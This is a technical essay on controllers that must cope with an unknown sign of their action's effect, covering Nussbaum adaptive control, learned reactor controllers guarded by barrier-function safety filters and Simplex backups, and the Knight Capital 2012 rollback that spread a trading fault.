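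Nguyen's own method has the same dependence. It adds a term of strength ν to the adjustment rule, and in the Rohrs example ν must be at least 0.117. When adaptation is very fast, the method amounts to a feedback gain of 2/ν, so this minimum is equivalent to the old limit of 17. Nguyen calculated this minimum from the full equation of the plant, including the part that the original controller's designer had supposedly ignored. Nguyen acknowledges that the robust methods reduce these problems but do not eliminate them when the uncertainty is not fully known.

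The mathematical guarantees also have conditions. The older proofs assumed that the plant's lag under suitable fixed gains never exceeds 90 degrees. With the initial gains of the Rohrs example, it passes 90 degrees at about 4 radians per second. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves a criterion for controllers that change their gains slowly. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) uses projection to prove robustness against neglected dynamics, but for linear plants that do not change over time and whose internal states are all measurable. That proof does not cover the X-15, which changed a great deal within seconds.

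French, Ilchmann and Ryan, in *Robustness in the Graph Topology of a Common Adaptive Controller*, study the rule that fails in the run with the constant disturbance, u = −kx with dk/dt = x². They prove that it works, with the gain settling at a finite value, even under disturbances whose total energy is finite. This includes a brief shock but excludes a constant disturbance or an endless oscillation, because its energy keeps adding up and the gain keeps growing. The proof also requires a plant with no inverse response and an input that acts directly on the output's rate of change. The neglected dynamics do not meet the second condition, because they make the input reach the output only through further lags. The designer must also know the control direction, which some adaptive controllers try to avoid assuming.

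## A controller that must discover which way its action works

The rule dk/dt = x² raises the gain k for as long as a deviation x persists, so whether the controller works depends on the sign that the designer gave the feedback. In the system dx/dt = bu with b = −1, the feedback u = −kx has the wrong sign. It enlarges the deviation, which makes the gain rise faster. If x starts at 0.1 and k at zero, both become infinite within 16 units of time.

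In 1983 the control theorist A. S. Morse asked whether one smooth controller, with no abrupt switching, could stabilise every system dx/dt = ax + bu in which b is not zero, without knowing the sign of b. Morse conjectured that no such controller exists. R. D. Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983), according to *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023), a survey of related methods.

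### Nussbaum's answer

The version that control theorists now use is

u = N(k)x, dk/dt = x²

In Nussbaum's original, k changed in proportion to x rather than x², as Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) recount. The function N swings between positive and negative values, and the swings widen as k grows. While the deviation persists, k keeps growing, and N eventually reaches a value that has the right sign and is large enough. The deviation then dies out and k stops growing.

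The swings of N must widen, and its average between 0 and k must also reach arbitrarily large positive and negative values as k increases. Functions with this property are called Nussbaum functions. The function k sin k lacks it because its average stays close to −cos k. With a = 2 and b = 1, a controller using k sin k never stops the growth. In their note on positive and negative feedback, Berger and colleagues give k sin √k as a function that works. Its average is roughly −2√k cos √k, which is unbounded in both directions.

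The proof takes a few lines. Multiplying the system's equation by x gives

x·dx/dt = (a + bN(k))x² = (a + bN(k))·dk/dt

Integrating from k = 0 and dividing by k gives

x²/(2k) = x(0)²/(2k) + a + b·(average of N from 0 to k)

If k grew without limit, it would pass through every positive value, including some at which b times the average is too negative for the other two terms to offset. The right-hand side would then be negative, which is impossible because the left-hand side cannot be negative. So k must stay below some limit, and since it never falls, it approaches a fixed value. The total of x² over all time is therefore finite, and because x changes at a limited rate, it must approach zero.

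### A seventyfold detour

The proof establishes where x ends up. The same equation also shows how far x strays on the way. With a = 0, N(k) = k sin √k and s = √k, it becomes

x² = x(0)² + 4b[(6s − s³)cos s + (3s² − 6)sin s]

Let x start at 0.1. If b = −1, the deviation shrinks from the start, but if b = +1, it grows until N changes sign at k = π². At that point the bracket equals π³ − 6π, about 12.2, and the deviation is √(0.01 + 48.6), about 7.0, or seventy times its starting value.

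The deviation takes about 22 units of time to reach 0.85, then only about one more to reach 7.0. Half a unit later it is back at 0.1 and falling, with k close to 15 and a feedback of about −10x, so the controller has succeeded by Morse's criterion.

A smaller disturbance would barely have lowered the peak, since x(0)² contributes almost nothing to it. Starting from 0.001, the deviation still reaches 7.0, although it takes about 5,800 units of time.

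The choice of N matters, but a designer cannot exploit it without knowing the system. The table compares k sin √k with k² cos k, another standard choice.

| Growth rate a | Control direction b | Peak with k sin √k | Peak with k² cos k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | +1 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 1 | +1 | 8.3 | 2.1 |

In the third row, both controllers first push in the right direction. With k² cos k, that push is too weak to stop the growth, so k keeps increasing and N passes through a long stretch with the wrong sign. A controller that starts in the right direction can therefore still push the wrong way later if its first push is too weak.

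The method typically produces large excursions. Brogliato (1992) called its transient behaviour "quite violent", and *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (Wang, Guay and colleagues, 2023) states that overshoot appears in almost every paper that uses the method. The worst published figure here comes from *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control* (Fu and Barmish, 1986), which simulated a related controller, based on work by Bengt Mårtensson, that searches through possible feedback gains. The output rose from 1 to a peak of 300,000.

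### Noise and a slow sensor

Measurement noise makes k drift upwards, as in the Rohrs example. There the drift crossed a single stability limit, but here it repeatedly takes N from the right sign to the wrong one. Fu and Barmish showed this with k² cos k and a small, fast measurement error, and concluded that arbitrarily small persistent noise could destabilise the system. Later bursts are also larger. For a = 0 and b of size 1, the integrated equation gives a burst a peak of about 2k, so one that begins with k near 100 reaches about 200, however small the noise that triggered it.

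The adjustment rule can prevent some of this. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters found that if k changes in proportion to x, a disturbance as large as 1000 cos 10t has little effect, because its positive and negative halves cancel in k. Their result requires the running total of the disturbance to stay bounded, so it doesn't cover a constant disturbance. A dead zone, one of the repairs for the Rohrs example, handles any bounded disturbance to the system.

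A lag is harder to repair. Psillakis (2014), in *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example*, describes a system that Tryphon Georgiou and Malcolm Smith published in 1997. The controller receives a sensor reading y instead of x itself:

dx/dt = bu, dy/dt = M(x − y)

A larger M means a faster sensor. Georgiou and Smith showed that with k² cos k the system diverges when M is greater than 1, so even a very fast sensor does not prevent this.

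Any fixed gain with the right sign would stabilise this system, but the lag weakens the correct push much more than the wrong one. With M = 4, the deviation shrinks at a rate of only 2 per unit of time when bN = −100, but grows at a rate of 18 when bN = +100. Without the lag, both rates would be 100. Once the deviation is large, k passes through the values that give the right sign so quickly that the deviation has little time to shrink, and the next push in the wrong direction is even stronger.

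One remedy, from Romeo Ortega and colleagues, replaces k with y²/2 plus λ times the accumulated y², where λ is a positive constant. This quantity can fall as well as rise, so it does not necessarily move quickly to the next reversal. Psillakis proved that the remedy works for an unstable linear system if M is greater than a + λ and the swinging function is a true Nussbaum function. The designer no longer needs to know the sign of b, only that the sensor is fast enough for the instability.

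### When there are several signs, or the effect varies

The proof above also relies on b being constant, so that b can be taken outside the average. If b kept its sign but were twice as large whenever N had the wrong sign, the wrong-way swings would outweigh the others every time, because successive swings of k² cos k cover nearly equal areas. The contradiction would then never arise. Systems with several inputs have a similar problem, because each input has its own N and a large wrong-way term from one can mask the right-way term from another.

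Wang and colleagues report that Zhiyong Chen published a counterexample in 2019 showing that existing Nussbaum functions do not always work with several or time-varying coefficients of unknown sign. *Asymptotic Tracking Control of Uncertain MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (2022) adds that many earlier results for varying coefficients held only over a finite time.

In Chen's newer functions, each swing outweighs everything before it. Each swing of exp(k) sin k covers about 23 (e^π) times the area of the previous one, so the size of b can vary by nearly that factor. For exp(k²) sin k, the ratio grows without limit, so the controller can tolerate any bounded variation. The drawback of this stronger guarantee is a larger deviation at the start, which reaches about 34 instead of 7.0 in the worked example with b = +1.

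*Novel Nussbaum-Type Function based Safe Adaptive Distributed Consensus Control* (2022) tries to avoid such shocks by capping the height of the swings and making them last longer. It gives each N a different frequency so that they do not cancel each other out. But a capped function cannot stabilize a system whose growth rate exceeds the cap times the size of b.

Yu, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Distributed Adaptive Resilient Consensus Control*, study a case in which an attacker determines the unknown sign. A group of machines tries to agree on a common output, and the attacker alters the encoded commands so that some actuators receive −u instead of u. Earlier proofs for several differing signs covered only functions that grow like exp(k²). Yu and colleagues proved that slower-growing functions also work, which should reduce the spikes.

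Their stability lemma still requires each coefficient to keep the same sign throughout. *Adaptive Control with Global Exponential Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also assumes an unknown but unchanging direction. An RBMK control rod would violate this assumption, because its effect could change sign during a single insertion.

### Ways to limit the excursion

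Extremum seeking avoids the long wrong-way swings by adding a fast oscillation to the input. This causes a ripple in x that has the sign of b. The controller multiplies the ripple's effect by the same oscillation and sends the result back through the input, where it is multiplied by b a second time. The average push is therefore proportional to b², which is positive whether b is positive or negative.

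*Extremum Seeking Nonovershooting Control of Strict-Feedback Systems Under Unknown Control Direction* (Lu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make an output follow a moving target while staying below it. In the paper's simulation, a Nussbaum controller that began with the wrong sign overshot the target heavily and then converged to it exactly. The paper's own controller kept the output almost entirely below the target, but brought it only close to the target.

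Lu and colleagues also propose their controller as a safety filter, a component that overrides dangerous commands. They call designing such filters a longstanding challenge when nobody knows which way an override works. Their version takes over only once the output has crossed the limit. They prove that a high enough oscillation frequency keeps the overshoot small, but the proof does not specify how high it must be.

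At a high frequency, hidden dynamics can delay the ripple by more than a quarter of a cycle, which reverses the sign of the average push in a simple system. The simulation used 60 radians per second, where the neglected part of the Rohrs plant lags by about 150 degrees, more than the 90 degrees in a quarter cycle.

Fu and Barmish took a more conventional approach that requires more information from the designer. They assumed a bounded set of possible systems, for which a finite list of gains includes at least one that works for each system. Their controller tries a gain, checks whether the output is dying down fast enough, and moves to the next gain if it is not. The excursion is then at most a fixed multiple of the starting deviation.

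In the worked example, suppose the designer knows that b is either +1 or −1. The controller can apply u = x for 0.1 time units, then reverse the sign if x has grown. At worst, x rises by 11% instead of seventyfold. However, the bounded set excludes arbitrarily fast neglected dynamics, so Georgiou and Smith's objection also limits this guarantee.

Funnel control also keeps the error within a set limit, even when the sign is unknown. Its gain depends on the current error instead of accumulating over time. For an error limit of 1, the gain is k = 1/(1 − x²), which becomes infinite at the limit, and the input is again N(k)x. With N(k) = k sin √k, b = +1 and a start of 0.1, the error stays within the limit but grows to 0.948 and settles there, because N is zero at that point and the input pushes the error back down just above it. A limit that tightens over time would force the error down. As Berger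 and colleagues acknowledge, the basic theory assumes that the input has no maximum strength.

### When the first attempt may be the last

Morse's criterion sets no time limit and permits any finite excursion. Suppose that equipment in the worked example breaks when x reaches 5. This happens when k is about 5.3, almost exactly where the controller pushes hardest in the wrong direction during its first swing. The proof guarantees that the controller would later reverse, but the equipment would already be broken. Such a guarantee is useful only if the system can survive every attempt the controller makes before it succeeds.

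Recent designs suggest that engineers still prefer to establish the sign of b beforehand. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) and *Beyond Nonlinear Small-Gain Design* (2026) both present adaptive controllers that work without a known lower limit on the size of b, but both papers assume that b is positive.

A brief trial can show a controller which way its action works when the system's design does not, but the RBMK shows how such a trial could mislead. In all three Soviet computer models of the accident, the emergency shutdown reduced reactivity for about a second before increasing it. If the models are right, a one-second trial would have indicated that the rods worked, because it would have ended before the increase.

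## Learned controllers behind a safety filter

Engineers can also train a controller on examples or in a simulator, to try to settle the direction of an action before the controller goes into service. The learned controller is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers that turns measurements into actions. Training shapes its response mainly in the conditions that the training covered, so engineers often place a safety filter between the network and the plant. The filter checks each proposed action against a model and alters the action if the model predicts danger. It therefore depends on the model having the right sign for the action's effect.

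### How training sets the response

One way to train a network is to have it imitate an expert. In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) did this for a simulated pressurised-water reactor that must follow the grid's changing demand. Their expert was a program that plans 30 minutes ahead and can take up to a minute to choose an action. They recorded about 80,000 of its decisions and trained the network to minimise the average gap between its actions and the expert's. They then let the network control the simulated reactor, recorded what the expert would have done in the states it reached, and trained it again. This second round matters because a network's small errors lead it into states the expert would have avoided.

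In reinforcement learning, a controller learns without an expert by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Training shifts it towards actions that increase the expected total reward. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a simulated reactor cooled by molten salt. A single run of their detailed simulator takes days, and the method needs hundreds of thousands of trial steps, so they trained the controller on a simplified model fitted to the simulator's output.

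Both methods optimise an average over the states that occur in training, so states that never occur have no influence on it. Suppose an expert controls the unstable system with a = b = 1 by the rule u = −3x, and the training data cover deviations between −1 and 1. A network might learn u = −3x + 0.1x³, which differs from the expert's rule by at most 3.3% within that range. At a deviation of 5, the network's output has the right sign but is too weak to stop the deviation from growing. At 6, its output has the wrong sign, with u = +3.6 where the expert would use −18. New test data from the original range would not reveal the problem.

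Evaluating a controller on a learned model can be misleading. In *The driver and the engineer*, Bernat, Chen and colleagues estimated models of a small simulated system from data and designed the best controller for each one. In the hardest version of the system, with little data, many of these controllers made the true system unstable. Most of the destabilizing controllers had scored better on their estimated models than any controller could on the true system.

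In the reactor study, the networks performed much worse outside their training conditions. On 500 new runs with familiar patterns of demand, they kept the reactor within its limit in 94–97% of runs. When demand changed direction at short notice, they did so in only 10–26%, although the expert could handle all of those runs. A high average score did not predict these failures, which were not necessarily reversed responses.

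Flight tests have also given mixed results. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) reviews NASA's 2006–2008 tests of an F-15 with a neural network that kept learning in flight. The network generally improved pitch control after structural damage. With faults in the control surfaces, the results ranged from slight improvements to a tendency for the pilot's inputs to cause oscillations in roll.

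### What a barrier function guarantees

Many safety filters use a control barrier function. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a tank whose water must stay above a minimum level, h could be the height of the water above that level. The safe set consists of all states x with h(x) ≥ 0, and the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

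where α is a positive constant. Under this condition, h can never fall below h(0)·e^(−αt), so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. The system may approach the boundary, but only ever more slowly. With α = 1 per second, it can lose at most 63% of its remaining margin in a second.

The filter passes the proposed action unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes this as supervising a controller whose design does not matter. A filter can therefore protect a system from a network that nobody fully understands, provided the filter's model is correct.

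The function h must also account for the limits of the equipment. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is finding a valid h when actions have a maximum strength. For instance, in the unstable system with a = b = 1 and u limited to between −3 and 3, the filter can protect the system only within the recoverable region, which extends to deviations of 3.

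### A filter with the wrong sign

Let x be the height of the water above the minimum, and let a pump change it at the rate dx/dt = bu. The filter's model has b = +1, but someone has connected the pump backwards, so the true b is −1. With h = x, α = 1 per second and x = 0.5, the filter accepts any u of at least −0.5.

| Proposed action | Filter's response | True change in level with the filter | Without the filter |
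| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2 | Passes it | −2 per second, reaching the minimum in 0.25 s | The same |
| −2 | Changes it to −0.5 | +0.5 per second | +2 per second |

In the first case the filter does not help. In the second it clips a safe action, which slows the water's movement away from danger.

A leak turns this into a full reversal. Suppose the leak lowers the level by 1 per second, and the learned controller has learned the pump's true direction by trial and error. It proposes u = −2, which would raise the level by 1 per second. The filter's model predicts a fall of 3 per second, so the filter replaces the action with +0.5. The water reaches the minimum 0.29 seconds later, even though the controller would have kept the level safe without the filter.

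The filter also makes things worse once the water is below the minimum. Without the leak, a controller that proposes u = 0 at x = −0.1 would keep the level constant. The filter instead requires u to be at least +0.1, which lowers the water further, and the shortfall then grows 2.7-fold every second.

An error in the size of b would be harmless in the tank without a leak. If b were 0.5 or 2, the water level would approach the minimum more slowly or more quickly than planned, but would not fall below it. The filter could not safely use Nussbaum's method to find the sign of b during operation, because the search includes pushes in the wrong direction.

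Common robustness tests can miss a wrong sign. *V-OCBF* (2025) tested filters for a simulated ground vehicle by adding random noise of up to 20% of the possible control action. Safety fell only slightly, which is useful evidence about small errors. But the noise averages to zero, so the test doesn't show how the filters would handle a reversed sign, which pushes the wrong way every time.

### Harm from a correct model

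A filter can cause trouble even if its model is perfect. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show that enforcing a barrier condition can make other parts of the system run away when they would have stayed under control without the filter. A small example, constructed here to illustrate the effect, has two quantities and one action:

dx/dt = z + u, dz/dt = −u

The filter keeps x positive, but nobody has set a limit for z. A constant positive u first raises x but steadily reduces z, which eventually pulls x down (an inverse response).

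Suppose the controller uses u = x + 3z, starting from x = 1 and z = −1. Without the filter, x dips to −0.45, and then x and z both settle at zero. With the filter and α = 1, x shrinks as e^(−t) and never crosses the boundary. But z becomes −(e^t + e^(−t))/2, which is about −74 after five seconds and still growing in magnitude. The action needed to hold x up also grows, so real equipment would eventually reach its limit. x would then fall much further below zero than it would have without the filter.

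Choi and colleagues derive conditions under which the whole system stays bounded. To apply these conditions, the designer must check how the other quantities, as well as the protected one, behave while the filter is acting.

### How filters perform on learned models

In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) tested a filter that used a model learned from data. They fitted the model, which is linear in an enlarged set of variables, to 10,000 simulated steps with random actions. To allow for the model's errors, they tightened the barrier condition by a margin, ρ. In a separate set of 2,000 steps, the model's error in the direction that mattered for safety exceeded ρ 5% of the time. They then trained a controller by reinforcement learning with the filter in place.

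The table shows the share of time steps on which the system broke its limit. In the cart-pole task, a cart balances a pole and must stay within a short stretch of track. The quadrotor must stay above a minimum height, and in the last two tasks a robot runs under a speed limit.

| Simulated task | Margin ρ | No protection | Penalty in training | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23% | 22% | 0% |
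| Cart-pole, following a path | 0.0009 | 35% | 18% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, following a path | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Walker | 0.70 | 78% | 13% | 37% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.78 | 98% | 98% | 83% |

The filter worked well where the model was accurate. The linear model could not predict the abrupt changes in speed when the running robots' feet hit the ground. On Walker, a method that adjusts the training penalty automatically did far better than the filter, with violations on 3% of steps. On HalfCheetah, the filter also reduced the reward by 70%.

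Once a robot is far over the speed limit, the filter's condition is more likely to be impossible to meet than trivial. Kushwaha and Biron's formula requires the next value of h to be at least 0.1h + ρ, so on Walker, where h fell as low as −7.8, the robot would have had to return almost to the boundary in one step. This conflicts with their suggestion that every action satisfies the condition at such speeds. When no action meets the condition, the filter relaxes it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

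The safety proof assumes that the model's error never exceeds ρ and that an acceptable action always exists. But ρ was set using steps from random actions, not from the trained controller, and by construction the error exceeded ρ on 5% of those steps. Kushwaha and Biron calculate that a useful guarantee over 1,000 steps would need roughly 100,000 error measurements. No proof therefore covers the zeros for the cart-pole, though they are good test results over three training runs.

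The quadrotor task shows how a filter can get the direction of an action's effect wrong. Thrust changes vertical speed directly, but height only afterwards. When h depended on height alone, the modelled effect of an action on h was about 0.00005, small enough for a slight fitting error to flip its sign. Including vertical speed in h made the effect 40 times larger.

Other filters have done better in the same suite of simulations. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports no violations during training and no loss of final performance. It recommends the most permissive filter available, because a filter that forbids too many actions can prevent the controller from learning to perform well.

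The evidence for reinforcement learning with barrier filters in reactors is weak. Park's *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control* combines the two for a simulated small reactor and reports no safety violations, but it gives results for only one of the three limits. In the harder test, the power error peaked at 40%, compared with 16% for a conventional controller. The filter uses a neural network to estimate the effect of each action. Park tested the design by changing several plant parameters by 5–15%, which altered the size of effects but did not test a reversed effect.

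Sun and colleagues trained their reactor controller with a penalty instead of a filter. The penalty rises during training until the controller breaks the limits less often. They report that this method had the lowest violation rate of those they compared, but such a penalty does not check individual actions once the controller is running.

### Bounds that exclude a reversed effect

If a designer does not know b exactly, the filter can require an action to be safe for every plausible value of b. In the leaking tank at x = 0.5, an action must satisfy bu ≥ 0.5.

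| Range of b that the designer allows for | Action that is safe throughout the range |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 2 | At least 1 |
| 0.1 to 2 | At least 5 |
| −1 to +1 | None |

Caution is therefore not enough, because the filter needs stronger actions as the lower limit approaches zero, and if the range includes both positive and negative values, no action is safe across the whole range.

In *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024) rule out a reversal by assuming that the input's effect always exceeds some positive number. They argue that this holds for many mechanical systems, where the effect depends on inertia. Their filter also requires the estimated effect to be large compared with its uncertainty. An estimate of 1 ± 0.6 would exclude a reversal, but with 1 ± 1.2 the effect could be negative. When the uncertainty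 grows too large, the controller collects data by applying larger inputs in a safe direction, so the designer must already know which direction that is.

*Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) addresses when to take such measurements, using the example of one car following another. The method keeps checking that it has enough information about the brakes while the car ahead is still far away. It takes new measurements whenever the uncertainty about braking becomes critical, so that at least one safe action is available when the gap closes. This guarantee holds with high probability, but it assumes that h is a valid barrier for the true system and that the unknown effects vary smoothly enough for nearby measurements to predict them. Castañeda and colleagues note that most earlier methods with guarantees assumed either no uncertainty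 about the effects of actions or data that covered those effects thoroughly.

A filter can also compare several complete models. *LBA-CBF* (2026) ranks a finite set of candidates by how well they predicted recent behaviour. A tolerance setting determines whether the filter must satisfy only the best candidate, several of them, or all of them. This could catch a pump connected backwards if the set includes that possibility and the pump has been running. If u has stayed at zero, models with b = +1 and b = −1 make the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them.

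### A verified backup controller

The Simplex design relies on a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. The learned controller runs the plant while a monitor checks that the backup could still recover it. If the next action might put the plant in a state from which the backup could not recover it, the monitor switches control to the backup.

This requires a reliable backup and a timely switch. In the earlier unstable system, with a = b = 1 per second and actions limited to 3, the backup can recover only from deviations below 3. A faulty learned controller might push the wrong way at full strength until the next check. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds must therefore switch to the backup once the deviation reaches 2.4, and one that checks every 0.5 seconds must switch at 0.64. If checks are 0.7 seconds apart, no starting point is safe.

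Beja-Battais and colleagues used a similar arrangement for their reactor. At each step, a program simulated the network's planned actions over the next 30 minutes. If those actions would break the limit on the balance of power between the upper and lower halves of the core, the program handed control to the slower expert.

| Pattern of demand | Runs within the limit, network alone | With the expert as fallback | Steps on which the expert took over |
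| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 94–97% | 99.8–99.9% | 1.6% |
| Unfamiliar | 10–26% | 98.5–98.7% | 3.1% |

The improvement is large, and the combination still ran about seven times faster than the expert on familiar demands. But the table includes only runs that the expert could complete alone. The check did not prove that a safe action would still exist after the 30 minutes. In harsher runs, where even the expert broke the limit, the combination did about as badly.

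The fallback also solves a difficult optimisation problem, unlike the simple, verified controller used in Simplex. Both the fallback and the check rely on a simulation model. If that model had the sign of an action's effect wrong, both could fail together, like two shutdown systems with the same design flaw.

A conventional controller can also stay in control throughout. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*, Rigby, Wagner and colleagues (2026) added a signal from reinforcement learning to a conventional controller for a nuclear plant. They found that the conventional part kept the plant stable when the learned signal disappeared or became stuck at one value, although the stuck signal caused more trouble. This is sounder evidence for reactors than Park's, but the faults did not include a learned signal that actively worked against the conventional controller.

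### Training only stabilising controllers

Designers can also restrict what the network can learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor* (Neto, Capron and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a controller for an unstable chemical reactor. The training constraints use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that should keep falling. The paper reports better safety and stability.

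A stricter method searches only among controllers that are certain to stabilise the plant. Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing reinforcement learning control*, use a formula known as the Youla–Kučera parameterisation. If P describes how the plant responds to actions, every stabilising controller K for a stable plant has the form

K = Q/(1 − QP)

where Q is itself stable. The controller subtracts the response that P predicts from the measured output, so Q acts only on the target and on whatever the model did not predict. Training can change Q freely, as long as Q remains stable. In a comparison by Lawrence and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning often destabilised the system and had difficulty recovering.

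The proof assumes that the plant is linear and stable, with one input and one output, and that an upper limit on the plant's complexity is known. It also requires an accurate model, which Lawrence and colleagues build from measurements. Noise complicates this step. They show that with enough data, the model's predictions are very unlikely to grow without limit.

A sign error in the controller's model would remove the protection. For example, the plant might have a = −1 and b = −1 while the model has b = +1. If Q is a constant q, the controller's prediction and the measurement always move in opposite directions, and the difference between them drives the action. The system becomes unstable once q exceeds 0.5, whereas with the right sign every value of q would be safe.

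This plant would settle by itself, so an operator who sees the growing oscillation or drift could disconnect the controller, and the effect would not depend on b. In an unstable plant, such as an RBMK at low power, the disturbance would grow after the controller was disconnected, so the backup has to act, and in the right direction.

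## Knight Capital's 2012 rollback, which spread the fault it was meant to stop

When a new software release misbehaves, engineers can usually return to the previous one, which is called a rollback. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) gives the standard reason for keeping this option, which is that any change may introduce unexpected faults that make the current version worse than the last. Rollbacks are normally a sound safety action. They made up 15.2% of the remedies in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which describes them as widely used and efficient.

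On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, rolled back a software release to stop a fault and made the fault worse. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

### A function that could no longer stop

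Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and filled them by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once done this too. It counted the shares traded for each parent order and used that count as feedback to stop sending child orders when the parent order was filled.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code for use in another application. The move left Power Peg with no way of stopping, and nobody retested it. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing called Power Peg.

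In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. To mark orders for the programme, the programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched on Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg in the same release. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) adds that a deployment script failed without reporting an error. The SEC's order mentions only the technician. A check of all eight servers would have caught either mistake.

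### One order on two servers

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and the order carries the flag. On any of the seven updated servers, the flag starts the new code. The router sends out child orders and stops once it has bought 500 shares.

On the eighth server, the same flag starts Power Peg. The first few child orders fill the customer's order, but Power Peg keeps sending more in rapid succession because it no longer counts how much has been filled. Another part of Knight's system detects that the customer's order has been filled, but that information never reaches the router.

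In the roughly 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, 212 parent orders produced millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades, for over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Each parent order averaged about 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own. Its trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

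Knight lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute of trading. Its own shares fell by three-quarters in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Other firms had to bail it out, and one of them, Getco, merged with it the following year.

### The rollback

Knight's staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it, which left the old Power Peg function on all eight. Flagged orders that reached those seven servers then started Power Peg there too, and the SEC found that the rollback "worsened the problem".

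The SEC did not record why the staff chose this remedy. Only the seven servers with the new code were working correctly, but suspecting that code was reasonable because the trouble began on the day the new programme started.

The table compares the options, on the assumption that flagged orders reached the eight servers evenly.

| Action | New flagged orders that go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1 in 8 |
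| Remove the new code from seven servers, as the staff did | All |
| Remove the new code and stop using the flag | None |
| Copy the new code to the eighth server | None |
| Disconnect the eighth server | None |
| Disconnect the whole router | None, but no other orders get through either |

On this assumption, the rollback made new orders eight times as likely to go wrong as they would have been if Knight had done nothing. It was therefore a reversal, but unlike the RBMK's scram it had no recovery phase, and Knight's servers would have kept trading until somebody stopped them.

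The SEC order does not show how much the rollback cost, because it gives neither the time of the rollback nor the share of the loss that came after it. It also describes the 212 orders as received before the market opened, yet attributes the worsening to "additional incoming parent orders", so it is unclear whether the 212 include the orders mishandled because of the rollback.

### Why the old version was no longer safe

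The code that the staff restored had run without trouble until late July. It had been safe only because live orders had no reason to carry the flag before the exchange's programme began on 1 August. The rollback restored the old code, but orders for the programme still carried the flag.

Whether a rollback would help therefore depended on which code each server was running, and the staff did not know this. They thought all eight servers ran the new code. As with the RBMK's operating reactivity margin, the information could in principle be obtained, but the staff did not have it in front of them. A list of the version on each server would have shown that only one had the old code, which pointed to the right repair.

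Such a list has to come from the servers themselves. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes how a crash in the rollback routine can leave the official log showing a completed rollback while the new version is still running.

The SEC's findings help explain why Knight took 45 minutes to turn off the malfunctioning server, a delay that one character in the dialogue-form essay *Miscomputation in software* (2017) cannot believe. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but that account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new position came from. The monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, and Knight had no written procedure for such incidents.

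The one good clue was in 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to staff from 8:01. They referred to the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Engineers can also be misled into abandoning a rollback that is probably right. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) describes an incident in which a faulty release left bad data in a cache, a store of temporary data. The data survived the start of the rollback and made the old version look broken as well, so the engineer gave up on the rollback. Like the staff at Knight, who went ahead with a harmful rollback, the engineer had reason to think that restoring the code restored the whole system.

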